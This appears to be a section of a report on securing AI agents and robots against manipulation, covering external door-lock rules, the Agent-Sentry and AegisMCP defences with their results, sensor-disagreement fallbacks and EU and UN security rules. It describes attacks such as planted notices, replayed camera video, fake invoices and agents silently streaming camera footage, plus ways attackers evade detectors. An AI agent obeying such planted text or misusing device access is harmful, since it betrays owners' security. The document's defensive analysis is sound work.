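A language model can't enforce this rule by itself, because it doesn't firmly separate instructions from other text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that an agent can become a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. The researchers, from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, recommend fixed rules outside the model for actions with serious consequences.

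For the warehouse, a short program between the model and the door lock could apply the rule

open the door only if (a guard or the schedule has authorised it) and (trusted sensors show that it is safe)

The model can propose opening the door but can't change the rule. Authorisation has to arrive through a channel that nobody in the scene can write to, such as a signed message from the guard's terminal. This rule lets the robot read the notice without obeying it, whereas masking text prevents the robot from reading it at all.

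A notice that orders the robot to open the door fails the first condition. But if a guard has authorised the robot to open the door once the bay is clear, a replayed video of an empty bay can satisfy the second condition, so the rule still depends on reliable sensor data.

This protection makes the robot less flexible. If a fire traps someone behind a door, they can't get the robot to open it by holding up a sign. The designer has to provide another way to get the door opened, such as a call to the guard or a connection to the fire alarm. A designer might also let scene text make the robot more cautious, so that it obeys "wet floor" but not "open the door", though an intruder could then easily use such text to stop the robot.

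### Agent-Sentry and the source of each value

In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible check on software agents that handle tasks such as banking, email and shopping. Before the agent acts, Agent-Sentry checks where each detail of the action came from. A bank account number that the user typed is less suspicious than one from an incoming email.

A classifier first compares the action and its sources with earlier legitimate and malicious runs, and allows it, blocks it or marks it as unclear. For unclear actions, a second check looks for sensitive values, such as recipients, that appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source. A language model then judges any remaining actions against the user's request. With the learned version of the classifier, only 3.1% of actions reached the language model, which took about 1.2 seconds per action.

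The table shows results on two public sets of attacks, with two competing defences, CaMeL and Progent, for comparison.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, rules tested on the data used to make them | 94.3% | 95.1% | 5.5 s |
| Agent-Sentry, rules tested on new data | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.5 s |
| Agent-Sentry, learned classifier tested on new data | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.3 s |
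| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 s |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 s |

The first row is the study's headline result. Sequeira and colleagues justify it by arguing that the people who write the rules for Progent and CaMeL also see the whole environment in advance. The second row is more useful to an owner who wants to know how the defence handles unfamiliar requests, and there it blocks about one legitimate run in eight. On the researchers' own larger set of tasks, the learned classifier did much better, blocking 96.8% of attacks and allowing 96.4% of legitimate runs.

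Changing the wording of the attacks made little difference. Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of them in each of three styles. This did not test Agent-Sentry against an attacker who had studied it. The researchers acknowledge that a careful attack could imitate legitimate behaviour, for example with a fake invoice that looks normal except for the account number. In the warehouse, the intruder could similarly move the number 14 to another door, so that the robot opens the wrong one when the guard orders it to open door 14. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's report of where each value came from, although it checks some of these reports against the original text.

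For agents with cameras, the more serious gap is that Agent-Sentry's threat model assumes all data reach the agent without tampering, which excludes an attacker on the network. In the replay attack on the loading bay, the door number would still come from the guard's order and the video would still appear to come from the bay camera. The false video would change only the robot's reason for acting. Agent-Sentry would not check whether that reason was true, because it tracks only the sources of an action's details.

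### AegisMCP and the silent camera

*AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) looked for agents that misuse devices they have permission to control. Many agents operate cameras, locks and online services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests to outside tools. A series of individually legitimate requests can amount to misuse, as when an agent turns on a camera and sends the video to an unfamiliar address.

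AegisMCP records which tools an agent uses, what it installs and where it sends data, without reading the contents. Every ten seconds it turns these records into a graph of connections and scores unusual activity. It ran on a small home computer, using about a third of the processor on average and about 23 watts during analysis. The test home had 19 emulated devices and one real security camera.

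Silent camera streaming is one of the misuses the researchers want to detect, and they staged it in the test home. But their detection rates come from two other kinds of attack: stealing data through a chain of ordinary tools and installing a malicious tool server. At a threshold meant to limit false positives to 2%, AegisMCP caught 55.7% of attacks. A detector that used only network traffic caught 12.7%, but it raised no false alarms in the test, so it might have caught more with a looser threshold.

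The reported rate of 0.072 false alarms an hour, or about one every 14 hours, would be acceptable in a home. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, which describes tens of thousands of sessions over one or two days. At a 2% false-positive rate, even 10,000 sessions in 48 hours would produce about four false alarms an hour. The false-positive rate in the test was probably well below 2%, or the test covered far fewer sessions.

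The attackers sometimes tried to evade detection, for example by adding harmless steps, delaying at random or changing destinations. But they couldn't see the detector's settings and didn't adjust their behaviour in response to its alarms. The detector also analyses data in ten-second batches, so a camera that produces 4 megabits a second can leak 5 megabytes of video before the first batch ends.

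Zhan and colleagues assume that device firmware is trustworthy and exclude attacks that bypass MCP, which leaves out most of the known break-ins. The intruders in the Ecovacs and CameraSwarm cases, for example, didn't go through an AI agent. AegisMCP could help against a manipulated agent, but the owner would still need a strong password and a manufacturer that checks who owns each device.

### When the sensors disagree

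A detector is useful only if the robot responds well to its alarms. Stopping is the obvious response and prevents most collisions, but an intruder in the loading bay may want the robot to stop in the office corridor. In the test by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, a forged wall kept a vehicle stationary throughout the attack, and the San Francisco protesters immobilised driverless taxis with traffic cones.

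Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash, and pulling over requires the same perception that the car has just flagged as unreliable.

A more useful fallback treats each action separately. If the patrol robot's sensors disagree about the bay, it should keep the door locked, because an unnecessary delay is easier to undo than an intruder's entry. It can often keep moving at a lower speed. Suppose its most trusted sensor confirms that the next d metres are clear, the robot takes r seconds to react, and it brakes at b metres per second squared. It can stop in time at any speed v for which

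vr + v²/(2b) ≤ d

If the robot reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, 2 metres of confirmed space limits it to 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. With only half a metre, the limit falls to about 0.7 metres per second. The robot can then check the bay with its own camera and lidar, which don't depend on the gateway. It should also alert the guard through a channel that bypasses the gateway, such as a mobile network.

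This fallback assumes that the robot still has a reliable sensor. The inertial sensors that Nagata and colleagues fell back on, for instance, can't detect obstacles. If the robot has no reliable sensor left, it has to stop and call for help.

An attacker who knows the fallback can trigger it repeatedly. After ten false alarms in a night, a guard may ignore the next one or switch the check off. The owner should treat repeated disagreement as a fault to investigate, even when each alarm looks harmless. The robot should also save the raw sensor data from both sides of the disagreement for an investigator.

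### What European and UN rules require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products that connect to a device or network, including robot vacuums, security cameras and robots like the one in the warehouse. Under the regulation as adopted, its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to keep the data their products store, transmit or process confidential, protect data, commands and programs against unauthorised changes, and report any corruption of them. Products must also have secure default settings, prevent unauthorised access, collect only the data they need and receive security updates.

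Several failures in real products would be hard to defend under these rules, such as a cloud service that doesn't check who owns a robot, or encryption keys shared by every unit. Deception in the scene is a less clear case, because a poster that misleads a robot doesn't change any data without permission, so the requirement to protect data integrity doesn't obviously apply. But the act also requires a cybersecurity risk assessment based on how people will foreseeably use the product, and a regulator could reasonably expect a security robot's manufacturer to include posters in that assessment.

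The act's reporting duties apply earlier, from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties also cover products already on the market. The reports could eventually help to estimate how often attacks occur, although manufacturers send them to the authorities rather than publish them.

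Cars are exempt from the act because they have their own rules. UN Regulation 155 requires car manufacturers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation's list of threats includes forged messages from other vehicles and forged satellite-navigation signals. The protection it lists for these is verifying that incoming messages are authentic and unaltered. This check doesn't help against a laser aimed at a lidar or a sticker on a stop sign, because neither sends the car a message to authenticate.

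Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to test their security measures and to equip vehicles to detect attacks and preserve evidence for later analysis. It leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer and sets no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms.
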